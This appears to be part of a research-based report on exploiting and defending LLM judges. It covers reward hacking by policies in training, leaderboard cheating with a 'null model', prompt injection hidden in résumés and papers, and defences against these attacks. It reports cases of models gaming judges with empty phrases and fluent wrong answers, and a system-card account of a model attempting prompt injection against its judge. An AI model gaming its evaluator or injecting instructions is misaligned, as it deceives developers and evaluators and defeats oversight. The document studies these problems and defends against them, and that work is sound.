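It is hard to define which text counts as addressed to the judge. A test based on wording would catch a student who flatters the judge. Flattering a human teacher is annoying but not usually dishonest, and the teacher would ignore the compliment and grade the work. Judging by purpose instead would cover far too much. Applicants choose simple layouts so that software can read their résumés, and careers advisers tell them to repeat the exact terms in the job advert. It would be better to penalize only text that tells the judge what to do or decide, and to have the judge ignore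 anything else addressed to it.

None of the three tests catches prose tuned to a known model unless the writer's purpose counts, although such prose may influence the verdict more than flattery does. Banning it would be a mistake, because an applicant who studies the employer's model could submit the same text as one who asks a popular chatbot to correct her English. An evaluator enforcing the ban could distinguish the two applicants only by what they knew, and a ban on all AI-written prose would most hurt people writing in a second language. When the facts are true and every word is visible, an unearned advantage from style is a defect in the judge. The evaluator chose the model and can test for this defect by having the model compare different versions of the same résumé.

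## How does this compare with a model trained against an AI judge?

AI developers use LLM judges to train other models, and a model in training can learn to exploit its judge much as a dishonest submitter would. The training method is reinforcement learning. The model in training, called the policy, writes answers, the judge scores them, and the training software adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats, often for hundreds of steps.

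Developers tend to use an LLM judge where no simple rule can check the answer. A program can test whether two numbers match, but not whether medical advice is complete and clear. Some judges compare each answer with a reference answer, some apply a written rubric, and some are given only the question and the answer.

In the notation used earlier, training looks for a policy whose answers x get the highest average J(r, x), a target that doesn't include merit. If the judge gives high scores to some worthless kind of text and the policy happens to write it, training will make the policy write more of it. This is called reward hacking, which means gaining a high score from a flawed scoring method without doing the intended task. The policy is in the same position as the submitter, except that optimisation, rather than a motive, leads it to write text that scores well.

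Most of the experiments below use a training method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy writes a group of answers to the same question, often eight. The software takes each answer's score, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's spread. Answers that scored above the group's average become more likely, and the rest become less likely.

### A training run that collapsed

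*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a failed training run in which the judge was Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model, and had a reference answer for every question. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because it had stopped solving the problems and was writing only the sort of phrase that introduces a solution. The judge kept marking these responses as correct.

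The researchers then tried ten empty responses on a range of judges, using five sets of questions. Some were opening phrases and others were a single punctuation mark or a blank space. The false-positive rate here is the share of these empty responses that a judge accepted:

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
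| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The averages can be misleading, because a policy needs only one response that works. General-Verifier, a model built specifically to check answers, rejected most of the empty responses but accepted one opening phrase on 87% of the problems from a mathematics competition.

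The researchers built their own fix, Master-RM-7B. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled those sentences as wrong answers. They added these to 160,000 ordinary graded answers and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the whole set. None of the ten test responses appeared among the added examples, so the model had learned something more general than a list of responses to reject. It also agreed with human graders more closely than the untrained Qwen2.5-7B did.

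The added examples probably contributed less than the paper suggests. Multi-sub RM was trained from the same model on the 160,000 ordinary answers alone, and its average rate had already fallen from 12.6% to 1.1%. The added examples removed most of what remained, including most of the worst case. The judges' prompts also differed, which may account for part of the gap.

Asking the judge several times was much less successful. Zhao and colleagues had each of two judges reason before deciding, then took the majority of its five verdicts. Qwen2.5-7B's average false-positive rate rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but its worst case rose from 90.9% to 97.0%. Because the reasoning and the voting were changed together, we can't tell which caused the increases.

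Voting alone probably wouldn't have solved the problem. It reduces occasional mistakes, but if a judge is wrong about a phrase more than half the time, voting makes the mistake more frequent. For example, if a judge accepts an empty phrase 60% of the time and its verdicts are independent, a majority of five accepts it 68% of the time. If the judge accepts the phrase only 10% of the time, the majority accepts it less than 1% of the time.

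These judges are now old, and newer ones seem to have the flaw to a lesser degree. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) audited two Qwen models released in 2026. One accepted almost none of the empty responses, while the other accepted a lone bracket on 84.7% of problems but hardly any of the others.

### Which flaw will a policy find?

An audit of this kind lists a judge's flaws, but it doesn't show which of them a policy will exploit. Lyu and colleagues argue that training can only reinforce text that the policy already writes and the judge already accepts. They define the exposure of a pattern as

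exposure = N × p × f

where N is the number of answers the policy writes per training step, p is the share of them that follow the pattern (its propensity), and f is the judge's false-positive rate for it. Exposure is therefore the number of undeserved rewards to expect per step at the start of training.

Suppose a policy writes 256 answers a step, 2% of them consist of some empty phrase, and the judge accepts that phrase 60% of the time. The exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3 rewarded answers a step. If the judge accepts another phrase 90% of the time but the policy writes it in only 0.5% of answers, the exposure is about 1.2 rewarded answers a step. An audit of the judge alone would rank the 90% phrase as more dangerous, although the policy would be rewarded more than twice as often for the 60% phrase.

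To test this, the researchers trained a small policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, on maths problems with whole-number answers. Seven judges, used in turn, compared its answers with a reference. The 14 patterns included stray symbols, bare claims to be correct and messages disguised as system messages.

On its own, the policy almost never wrote any of the 14 patterns. Only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers fit one, so even a judge that accepted every pattern would have given about 0.03 undeserved rewards a step. The researchers therefore planted the patterns in the examples they used to prepare the policy for training. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and they rotated these percentages across three starting policies. This let them pair the same judge flaw with a policy that often wrote the pattern and another that rarely did.

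The policy came to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's false-positive rate alone correctly predicted that pattern in six runs, and propensity alone did so in two.

A score of 12 out of 12 is impressive with 14 patterns to choose from, but the runs weren't independent because they shared three starting policies. The score also doesn't cover the 24 runs without exploitation. A rough exposure threshold of 1.92 helps with those, since no pattern below it took hold in the main runs. On three judges that weren't used to set the threshold, it correctly classified eight of nine runs.

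Higher exposure also meant earlier exploitation. The fitted relationship is

ln t = 5.64 − 1.03 ln(exposure)

where t is the training step at which exploitation sets in. Doubling the exposure roughly halves the wait. The example with about three rewards a step would give t ≈ 89.

Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions before training ten further runs. In six of them, they planted only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose the amounts so that exposure disagreed with one of its two factors. Exposure correctly predicted the winning pattern all six times, and exploitation began within the predicted range of steps. In one run that closely resembled the example above, the more common pattern won at step 60. The policy wrote that pattern in 2.1% of its answers and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, compared with 90% for the rarer pattern.

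In the other four runs, the researchers blocked one pattern by rule, as a developer might after discovering a hack. In three of these runs, exposure predicted which pattern the policy would exploit. When the researchers blocked the pattern it had exploited before, the policy exploited a different one, and the block delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of how well it resisted exploitation. On hard problems, policies exploited a verifier with 97.9% accuracy in all three of its runs, but exploited the less accurate model it came from (93.3%) in only one. The verifier was worse at rejecting an answer that consisted of a single bracket. An employer who checks a judge only against human ratings of honest résumés could easily miss this kind of weakness.

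### Why hard problems matter

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the policy had solved only once or twice in eight tries. It never exploited a pattern on easy problems, even when exposure was high.

The reason probably lies in how GRPO compares answers. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

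Early in training, the judges that policies could exploit accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and 64% of answers to easy ones, so an accepted answer was worth about 1.9 on a hard problem and 0.7 on an easy one. A trick that works gains more over honest attempts when most of those attempts fail. But the hard and easy problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

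Exposure predicts only which pattern comes first. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the other pattern later took over, because the judge accepted it more often and the policy was still writing it.

The study's main weakness is that the researchers planted the patterns. In three control runs without planting, nothing happened. The results show how a policy chooses among tricks it already uses occasionally, and they come from one small model, one kind of maths and a known list of patterns. They don't show how often larger policies find such tricks unaided, although the collapsed run in 2025 shows that this can happen.

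### Wrong answers that read well

A person can at least spot a lone bracket easily. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) studied judges that had no reference answer, which makes them more like a model reading a résumé. Two small policies learned to answer school maths problems, and judges from several model families decided whether each solution was correct.

The judges accepted more and more answers, while accuracy on fresh problems stayed flat or fell. With the weakest Qwen judge, the smaller policy's acceptance rate rose from 68% to 100% as its accuracy dropped from 33% to 9%. The larger policy's accuracy improved by about 5 percentage points when the reward depended on the true answer. When the reward came from a judge, no combination of policy and judge gained more than 4 points. The smaller policy hardly improved even with the true answer as its reward, so the judges can't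 be the only reason for its lack of progress.

The policies mostly learned to write fluent but incorrect reasoning. In one example, the policy correctly found that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then added them up to 31 instead of 41. A judge with seven billion parameters accepted the answer. The answer doesn't address the judge or look like an attack, and a careless human grader might also have missed the error.

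Within the same family, larger judges did better. After 100 steps of training, the Qwen judge with 1.5 billion parameters accepted almost every wrong answer, and the one with 7 billion accepted about half. But size didn't reliably predict performance across families, because judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three developers gave very different results.

A detailed rubric doesn't necessarily close the gap. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a judge with a known flaw so that they could watch a policy discover it. Their reward was

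J_biased = J_unbiased + 0.5b

where J_unbiased is an ordinary judge's score against the rubric, and b is 1 if the answer has some irrelevant feature and 0 if it doesn't. The features were particular words, a blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a rigid format. The researchers tried each of them on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions.

The policy exploited the flaw in six of the eight combinations, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to exploit a feature sooner if good answers already contained it. Self-praise was less common in good answers than in bad ones early on, and the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit it on either task. It exploited features that were about as common in good answers as in bad ones, or slightly more common, much earlier. There were only six cases, but the pattern makes sense, because a policy learning to write good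 answers also learns to include features they often contain.

Self-praise did the most harm to real performance. On a separate test of health answers, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the unbiased judge, and 36.1 after training with the judge that rewarded self-praise. Real judges may be harder to exploit than this one, which gave the same bonus every time.

People can dislike what a model learns to write from an AI judge. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small model to predict the next line of a conversation, using a judge that compared its prediction with what the person really said. The judge's scores rose throughout training. Two human raters preferred the model's line to the real one 36.5% of the time before training, and never after it. The model had learned to write long, over-accommodating replies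 full of detail, which were more likely to include the information the judge checked for.

One possible response is to have the judge work out its own answer before it sees the submission, so that fluent working can't mislead it. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) tested this in a loop that repeatedly selected the best-scoring outputs. The loop favoured outputs that matched the judge's own answer, even when that answer was wrong. On a task the judge couldn't solve, this made the results worse, although the scores looked excellent.

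### People and policies

A model in training has far more chances to learn than a person does. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the model wrote 76,800 answers in a single run, all for the same unchanging judge. A job applicant might send out a hundred résumés, each to a different employer.

Feedback differs even more. The policy gets a score for every answer and a comparison with seven other attempts at the same question, so training can quickly pick up a small advantage. The applicant gets a rejection weeks later, usually without a reason, and can't tell whether the hidden line failed or the vacancy was already filled. Most people therefore can't find a judge's flaws by trial and error, and have to copy someone else's trick or rehearse on another model.

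People have a large advantage because they can understand what a judge is. Someone who reads about prompt injection can try it the next day. A policy can't get a reward for text it never writes, so Lyu and colleagues had to plant their patterns.

Reward hacking doesn't require intent. A lawyer may have meant to deceive the court, but a model that writes an empty phrase may only be repeating what training has reinforced. In that case, the fault lies with the judge and with the developer who relied on it. Intent is harder to rule out for models that can reason about their situation. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier version of that model attempted prompt injection against an LLM judge in fewer than ten cases, after the judge had repeatedly rejected its work.

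Fear of punishment can deter a person who has never encountered the detector, because she can imagine losing her job or licence. A model in training has nothing comparable to lose. A developer can subtract points whenever software catches a hack, but the penalty changes the model only after it has hacked and lost the points. Training will also favour any variant of the hack that the software misses.

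Tricks also spread differently in a trained model than among people. When training reinforces a trick, the policy soon uses it on many questions, and every copy of the finished model inherits it. People each have to hear of a trick and decide to use it, and many refuse. This may be why a trick can appear in most of a policy's answers within a few hundred training steps, while hidden text has stayed at around 1% of résumés for years. But people can pass a trick to strangers in every industry, whereas one learned by a policy normally stays in that model and the models derived from it.

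A developer can notice a change more easily than an employer can, because training leaves a dated record of every answer and score. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that compares early answers with late ones, and it found roughly where the hacking began in all six of their cases. Two simpler monitors, which looked at each step separately, missed three of the six. An employer with several years of applications on file could look for similar drift, which no single résumé would reveal.

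### Does exposure carry over to applicants?

The formula carries over easily. If an employer receives N applications, a share p of them contain a trick, and the judge wrongly accepts a share f of those, then N × p × f applications get through because of the trick. With N = 500, p = 0.01 and f = 0.6, that is three applications. The calculation works best when each submission faces a fixed standard. If applicants are competing for places, f will fall as more of them use the trick.

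But Lyu and colleagues used exposure to predict growth, and that prediction applies less well to applicants. In training, each reward makes the policy more likely to repeat what it did. An applicant who gets an interview through hidden text doesn't make anyone else more likely to hide text unless she tells them about it, and she may not know that it worked. Hidden text could therefore succeed many times without changing how the next year's applicants behave.

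Someone who handles many applications could get the feedback that a single applicant lacks. For example, a résumé-writing service with thousands of customers could record who gets an interview and revise its templates to match. Those templates could come to exploit a flaw in a popular judge without any employee knowing why they work. Exposure might predict the behaviour of such a service fairly well, although noise in real hiring would slow its learning.

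Lyu and colleagues also tried a second measure, which may suit people better:

p(f − q₀) / √(q₀(1 − q₀))

Here q₀ is the share of the policy's ordinary answers that the judge accepts at the start. A trick counts as useful in the numerator only if the judge accepts it more often than an ordinary answer. In one of the runs with a blocked pattern, exposure wrongly favoured a pattern that the judge accepted 30% of the time, when it already accepted 26% of other answers. Using the pattern would have raised the policy's acceptance rate very little, and the pattern never became common.

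For a human submitter, f − q₀ is close to Δ, the increase in her chance of success. Δ can be largest where honest submissions rarely succeed, so tricks should spread fastest among applicants for popular jobs and authors submitting to selective conferences. Similarly, policies exploited patterns only on hard problems.

Exposure can also help an evaluator decide what to test first. For every résumé with a hidden instruction, Zhang and colleagues found about 13 with hidden skills or similar content. The hidden content would therefore produce more false acceptances unless hidden instructions worked more than about 13 times as often. An evaluator who tested only hidden instructions would probably miss the larger problem. The comparison is rough because some of the hidden skills were presumably real.

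### Developers who game leaderboards

AI developers who compete on automatic leaderboards fall between applicants and models trained against a judge. An LLM judge scores each model's answers, and a high rank is good publicity. Like an applicant, a developer has a motive and a reputation to lose. But it may also be able to query the judge as often as it likes and see the exact score for each attempt.

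Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, showed how far such a developer could go. They entered a "null model", a program that ignores the question and always gives the same answer, on three popular leaderboards with a version of GPT-4 as judge:

| Leaderboard | Null model | Best genuine model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, adjusted for length) | 86.5% | 57.5% |
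| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The AlpacaEval figure for genuine models counts only verified entries. The best unverified entry had reached 78.5%.

Fixed answers that contained self-praise or told the judge which model to choose won less than 1% of the time. The successful answer imitated the layout of the judge's own form, so that the judge mixed up the answers it was comparing. The handwritten version won 76.8% of the time on AlpacaEval. The researchers raised this to 86.5% by making random changes to part of the text and keeping those that worked best on GPT-4.

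That search resembles reinforcement learning with a person directing it. The researchers also assumed that a cheat couldn't see the test questions, so they tuned the text on a public set of questions and found that it still worked on the test. This is much like a student rehearsing on practice questions, except that the student usually has to guess which model will grade the work.

A developer can gain an advantage without attacking the judge at all. If it submits several versions of a model and publishes only the best score, some of that score will be luck. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) cites evidence that 27 private versions of Meta's Llama 4 went through Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, before the launch, and that only the top scorer was published. The paper gives the expected gain from K equally good versions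 as

E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ

where the Zs are random draws from a standard bell curve and σ is the size of the leaderboard's random error. With 27 versions, the gain is about two σ.

An LLM judge makes this worse, because its quirks don't average out as those of human voters do. For a typical new model, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* projects a gain of 10 rating points with human voters and 41 with one LLM judge and one prompt. With a 41-point lead, a model would win about 56% of comparisons against a model that is really its equal. A grant applicant could do something similar by drafting ten versions of a proposal, scoring them all with a popular model and submitting the highest-scoring one.

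The null-model result is two years old and used a judge from 2023, so we can't use it to predict what the same trick would score today. The leaderboards are still in use. *JudgeArena* (2026) runs all three with an open judge that its developers plan to update as newer models appear. Each update should make text tuned to the old judge less effective. But anyone can download an open judge and search for its flaws in private, with as many attempts as a model gets when it is trained against a judge.

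Some benchmarks avoid the problem by not using a judge. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites Gaia2, a test of AI agents that compares what an agent did with a sequence of correct actions prepared by people. On 450 hand-labelled attempts, 99% of those its checker passed were correct, and it passed 95% of the correct ones. A model can't pass this kind of check with persuasive writing, but the method needs a task whose correct steps somebody can write down in advance, which nobody can do for a research paper or a career.

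## Which defences work when any submission may be hostile?

An evaluator can block most known kinds of hidden text by giving the judge only what a human reader would see. Defences against visible instructions are weaker, and no filter or training method lets a judge verify whether an applicant has the experience she claims.

Defences often look better in tests than they are, because researchers try them against a fixed list of known attacks. A real attacker can change an attack that fails. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported that almost no attacks got through, but the adapted attacks beat most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and, usually, many tries at the defended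 system. Few job applicants have either, so these results describe the worst case.

### Showing the judge only what a person sees

An evaluator can turn each page of a PDF into an image and read it with optical character recognition (OCR), because extracting the text directly also picks up hidden words. Sahoo and colleagues note that simple OCR often ignores hidden layers, while the converter in their experiments extracted them. The choice of converter can therefore determine whether a hidden instruction reaches the judge.

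This defence removes hidden text regardless of what it says, so it works as well on a list of invented skills as on a command. It also requires no accusation, so an applicant loses nothing if the software removes a harmless watermark.

OCR does nothing about instructions in visible text, and it makes mistakes. It may misread an honest applicant's unusual layout, or pick up faint text that a person would overlook. For grant applications, Bicakci instead proposes software that reads every layer of the file and keeps only the human-readable text and the section structure. This preserves the exact characters, but the software has to recognise each way of hiding text, and Bicakci accepts that no set of rules will cover them all.

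### Screening for injections

Screening software tries to identify submissions that contain an injection. It works best on the original file, because converting a PDF to plain text discards the position, colour and font that show whether a person could have seen the words. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) tested screening on generated one-page documents. Its detector, which used both the file's structure and its text, correctly classified 95.9% of a set of 973 injected files and 973 harmless variants of the same documents.

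A simpler detector that used only the text got a perfect score on the held-out files, but further checks showed that it relied on shortcuts in the data. Thienpreecha and Subramanian don't claim that their better detector would work on real documents or detect unfamiliar kinds of attack.

Zhang and colleagues, who had real résumés, built a second detector in addition to the one behind their 1% estimate. It shows a vision model the page images and the extracted text, and asks what text is missing from the images. Manual checks confirmed an estimated 92.7% of its flags, against 86.1% for the first detector, but the second took 25 seconds per résumé instead of about one and cost 134 times as much. Some of its false alarms were hallucinations in which the model reported visible text as hidden.

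They also tried three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 contained hidden text:

| Detector | Injected résumés found | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 7 of 100 | 58.3% |
| PromptGuard | 5 of 100 | 45.5% |
| DataSentinel | 87 of 100 | 0.9% |

DataSentinel must have flagged more than 90% of the résumés without hidden text. Since 1% of all the résumés contained hidden text, one picked at random would have been about as likely to contain it as one that DataSentinel flagged.

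PromptArmor did much better in its developers' tests. *PromptArmor* (2025) reports low error rates on the agent benchmark AgentDojo, even against attacks that software had adapted to get past it. The two results are compatible because the agent tests contain commands, while most of the hidden text in résumés lists skills. If about ten of the 100 injected résumés contained an instruction, PromptArmor may have found most of those instructions.

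Zhang and colleagues chose the 100 injected résumés from those that both of their own detectors had flagged, so the comparison doesn't show how much better those detectors are.

Screening is also used for research papers. *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper about AI-written peer reviews, describes a system that compares OCR output with the extracted text and checks any mismatch for a prompt. Its developers ran it on more than 3,000 documents, including every paper from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. The method depends on good OCR and can be expensive on a large scale.

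Determined attackers can get past filters that look only at text. Nasr and colleagues beat three of them more than 90% of the time and a fourth 71% of the time, using attacks that adapted to each filter's confidence score. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, and nearly all the hidden text in résumés so far has been of that kind.

### What a flag is worth

Even an accurate detector will make many false accusations if few people inject. Suppose 1% of 10,000 submissions contain an injection, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the innocent ones. It will correctly flag 90 submissions and wrongly flag 99, so only about 48% of its flags are right. In general, the share of flags that are right is

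ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of submissions with an injection, s is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is its false-positive rate, here the share of innocent submissions it flags.

Automatically rejecting every flagged submission would turn away 99 innocent people to stop 90 injections, and would still miss ten. For 95% of flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.05%, or one in 2,100 innocent submissions. Testing the detector on a few hundred innocent submissions couldn't establish a rate that low.

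The problem is worse for rarer attacks. In Zhang and colleagues' data, only about one résumé in 1,400 contained a hidden instruction. If a detector looked only for instructions and had the same error rates as in the example, about 6% of the résumés it flagged would actually contain one.

Test results can hide how often a detector's flags would be wrong in practice, because researchers usually include far more attacks than an evaluator would receive. Half the files behind Thienpreecha and Subramanian's 95.9% result contained an injection. If the detector's errors were split evenly between missed injections and false alarms, only about 19% of its flags would be right in a pool where 1% of files contained an injection.

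Zhang and colleagues' first detector does much better than the one in the example because it wrongly flags only about 0.2% of innocent résumés. Using two detectors can help further. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of the 517 résumés that both detectors had flagged, and all 100 contained a real injection. When only one detector had flagged a résumé, it was right about half the time. With the error rates in the example, requiring two detectors to agree would leave 81 correct flags and about one false one if their errors were independent, but detectors that rely on the same language model may well make the same mistakes.

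When a detector flags hidden text, the evaluator should remove that text and judge what remains. This does little harm if the flag is wrong. An accusation of misconduct needs much stronger evidence, starting with the hidden words themselves, and even those don't show who put them there. A detector that points to the exact passage is more useful for this than one that only gives a probability.

### Marking submitted text as data

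If a submission contains instructions, the judge may follow them instead of the evaluator's. One defence, spotlighting, uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest of the prompt. Another, prompt sandwiching, repeats the original task after the untrusted text. Both are easy to add. In Nasr and colleagues' tests on agents, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but attacks adapted to them succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

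One common kind of successful attack presented the attacker's request as a step needed to complete the agent's task, so reminding the agent of the task didn't help. The success of impersonation in *LongPIBench* suggests that a judge may be vulnerable for the same reason.

### Training judges to resist

Developers can also train a model to ignore injections by using examples of them. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained this way, 2% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo succeeded, compared with 96% of Nasr and colleagues' adapted attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) finds that this kind of training remains brittle when the examples don't cover enough different strategies. It also criticises existing defences for inspecting the incoming text without checking that the model's behaviour still fits the user's task. That check would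 help less with a judge, which can give a false verdict while still doing its assigned task.

The most recent evidence on trained resistance comes from Google DeepMind. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, created 100 scenarios in which an assistant uses software tools for a user. The attack succeeded if the assistant made one specific, unrelated tool call with the right details. The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts per scenario. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the model under attack resisted every attempt:

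| Model under attack | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.8 Flash), 150 attempts | Stronger attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 attempts | Stronger attacker, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest frontier model, resisted prompt injection far better than the other models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which are among the strongest open models. An evaluator that runs an open model to keep applicants' data in-house may therefore give up a lot of protection. The Gemini models also ran without the separate filters that Google normally adds.

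Argon withstood every attack by the older model but not those by a copy of itself, so a judge that is safe this year may become unsafe once applicants have better chatbots.

Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted Argon's attacks in 35% of scenarios when Argon had no saved strategies, but in only 5% when Argon could save each strategy that worked and reuse it in later scenarios. A résumé-writing service that kept track of its successes might improve in a similar way, although it would get much slower feedback.

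A lone submitter gets far fewer than 150 attempts at the evaluator's judge, and is more likely to copy a trick that worked elsewhere. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks reused from a public competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Trained resistance may therefore stop most copied commands. But these tests were all on agents, and an unrelated tool call is easier to recognise as a mistake than two extra points on a score. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did much worse in *LongPIBench*, where most tasks ended in a verdict.

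Another defence is to check the model's output with ordinary software. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defensive set-ups against an adaptive attacker that tried to make the model reveal secrets. Only a filter on the model's replies prevented every leak, over 15,000 attacks. An evaluator could use such a filter to stop a judge from revealing a confidential rubric, but not to catch a false verdict, which looks like any other verdict.

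### Scoring against a deliberately wrong answer

When a question has a known answer, an evaluator can test whether the judge is using it. In *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems*, Liu, Kondo and colleagues (2025) have the judge mark each submission twice, once against the true answer and once against a randomly chosen false one. An honest correct answer should pass the first time and fail the second. A submission that fails against the true answer counts as wrong. If a submission passes both times, the judge's verdict doesn't seem to depend on the reference answer, and the system reports an attack.

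They call a submission a blind attack if, for a given question and submission, the verdict doesn't depend on the true answer. A command to award full marks would count if it worked. Their experiment used an odder attack, in which the submitter slightly rewords the question and hands it in as the answer. OpenAI's o1 accepted 599 of 600 such submissions when it marked them only against the true answer. With the second marking, the system caught 598 of these submissions and flagged none of the 600 correct answers.

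The defence did less well with other judges. With GPT-4o it caught 571 attacks but also flagged 19 of the 600 correct answers, or about 3%. At that rate, if only 1% of submissions were attacks, most of the flagged submissions would be false alarms. With Llama-3.1-8B it flagged 375 of the 600 correct answers, so it would be useless.

The experiment probably exaggerates both the danger and the success of the defence. The ordinary marking prompt told the judge to accept a submission that "aligns with the question", and a reworded question arguably does. The second prompt explicitly told the judge to accept rewordings, so it was designed to expose the only attack tested. Liu and colleagues didn't test attackers who knew about the second marking.

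The failure of a similar defence for agents suggests that such attackers might succeed. MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless substitute task and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action both times. Nasr and colleagues beat it 76% of the time without using knowledge of how it worked, and 95% of the time with that knowledge, by finding text that affected the two runs differently.

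Essays, research papers and résumés have no single right answer to replace, so an employer could instead score a software engineer's résumé, x, against the rubric for a nursing job, r′. A high score J(r′, x) would suggest that something in the résumé is overriding the rubric. This test might expose a command to hire the applicant, but not invented programming experience, which should score as badly for a nursing job as real programming experience would.

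### Using several different judges

An injection that fools one model may fail on another, so an evaluator can compare several models' verdicts. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that the defences that survive adaptive attacks tend to use signals that an attacker can't easily manipulate, such as disagreement between models.

The benefit of using several judges depends on whether they fail together. If an injection has a 30% chance of fooling each of three judges, and their failures are independent, it will fool a majority about 22% of the time and all three about 3% of the time. If the same wording fools all of them or none, a panel is no safer than one judge. The real figure is probably in between, since models have different weaknesses but learn from much of the same text.

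An evaluator will learn more from a large disagreement between judges than from their average score. If two judges give a paper four out of ten and a third gives it ten, the evaluator should find out why before using any of the scores. Honest work can also divide judges, particularly if it is unusual, so disagreement is not in itself evidence of cheating.

A panel of AI judges gives little protection against false evidence, because every judge reads the same invented job history. It can reduce the influence of one judge's stylistic preferences, but not of preferences that the judges share. The judges largely agree about which AI models write the best job applications.

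### Checking claims, and penalties

To catch false claims, an evaluator still has to check submissions against evidence that the submitter didn't write. An employer can ask a university to confirm a degree, and a journal can ask for the data and rerun the analysis. An AI agent that checks an applicant's claims on her personal website is still reading text she controls, and she can put an injection there.

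Checks like these cost too much to run on every submission, so evaluators tend to save them for finalists. By then the injection may already have pushed honest people out. Suppose an employer shortlists ten of 500 applicants, finds that five invented their experience, and interviews only the other five. The honest applicants who should have had those places still lose out. The employer needs to refill the shortlist with the next-ranked candidates and check them too.

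Penalties can discourage both hidden commands and lies, but only if submitters expect to be caught. Better detection therefore makes the threat of punishment credible, as well as helping the evaluator remove injections. But an evaluator that relies on a weak detector to decide whom to punish will also punish many people who did nothing wrong, and honest applicants may stop applying. It should at least keep the original file, so that anyone it accuses can have the evidence examined independently.

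### A signed record of a secret evaluation

Bicakci's design for grant agencies combines secrecy with a way to check what the agency did. Applicants don't see the model or the rubric, but an auditor can verify which ones the agency used. The design relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints of digital files. Changing even one character of a file produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from its hash. The record is built up as follows:

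1. The agency's software computes a hash of the file exactly as the applicant submitted it. It then removes the hidden content, notes anything suspicious in a report, and computes a second hash of the cleaned text.
2. The evaluation runs in a sealed area of the computer's processor, which even the company operating the computer can't read. When this area starts up, the processor measures the program, model, rubric and prompt template loaded into it, and signs the result.
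3. An outside verifier compares this measurement with a public list of approved hashes, which the agency signed when it adopted its policy. The list commits the agency to a particular model and rubric without revealing what they contain.
4. Inside the sealed area, the software confirms that it has received the right cleaned text, joins it to the rubric and instructions, and hashes the full prompt. The model then writes its scores and reasons, and the software hashes those too.
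5. The software signs a bundle containing all four hashes, the processor's signed measurement, the time and the evaluation itself. The agency stores the bundle in a log that reveals any later change or deletion.

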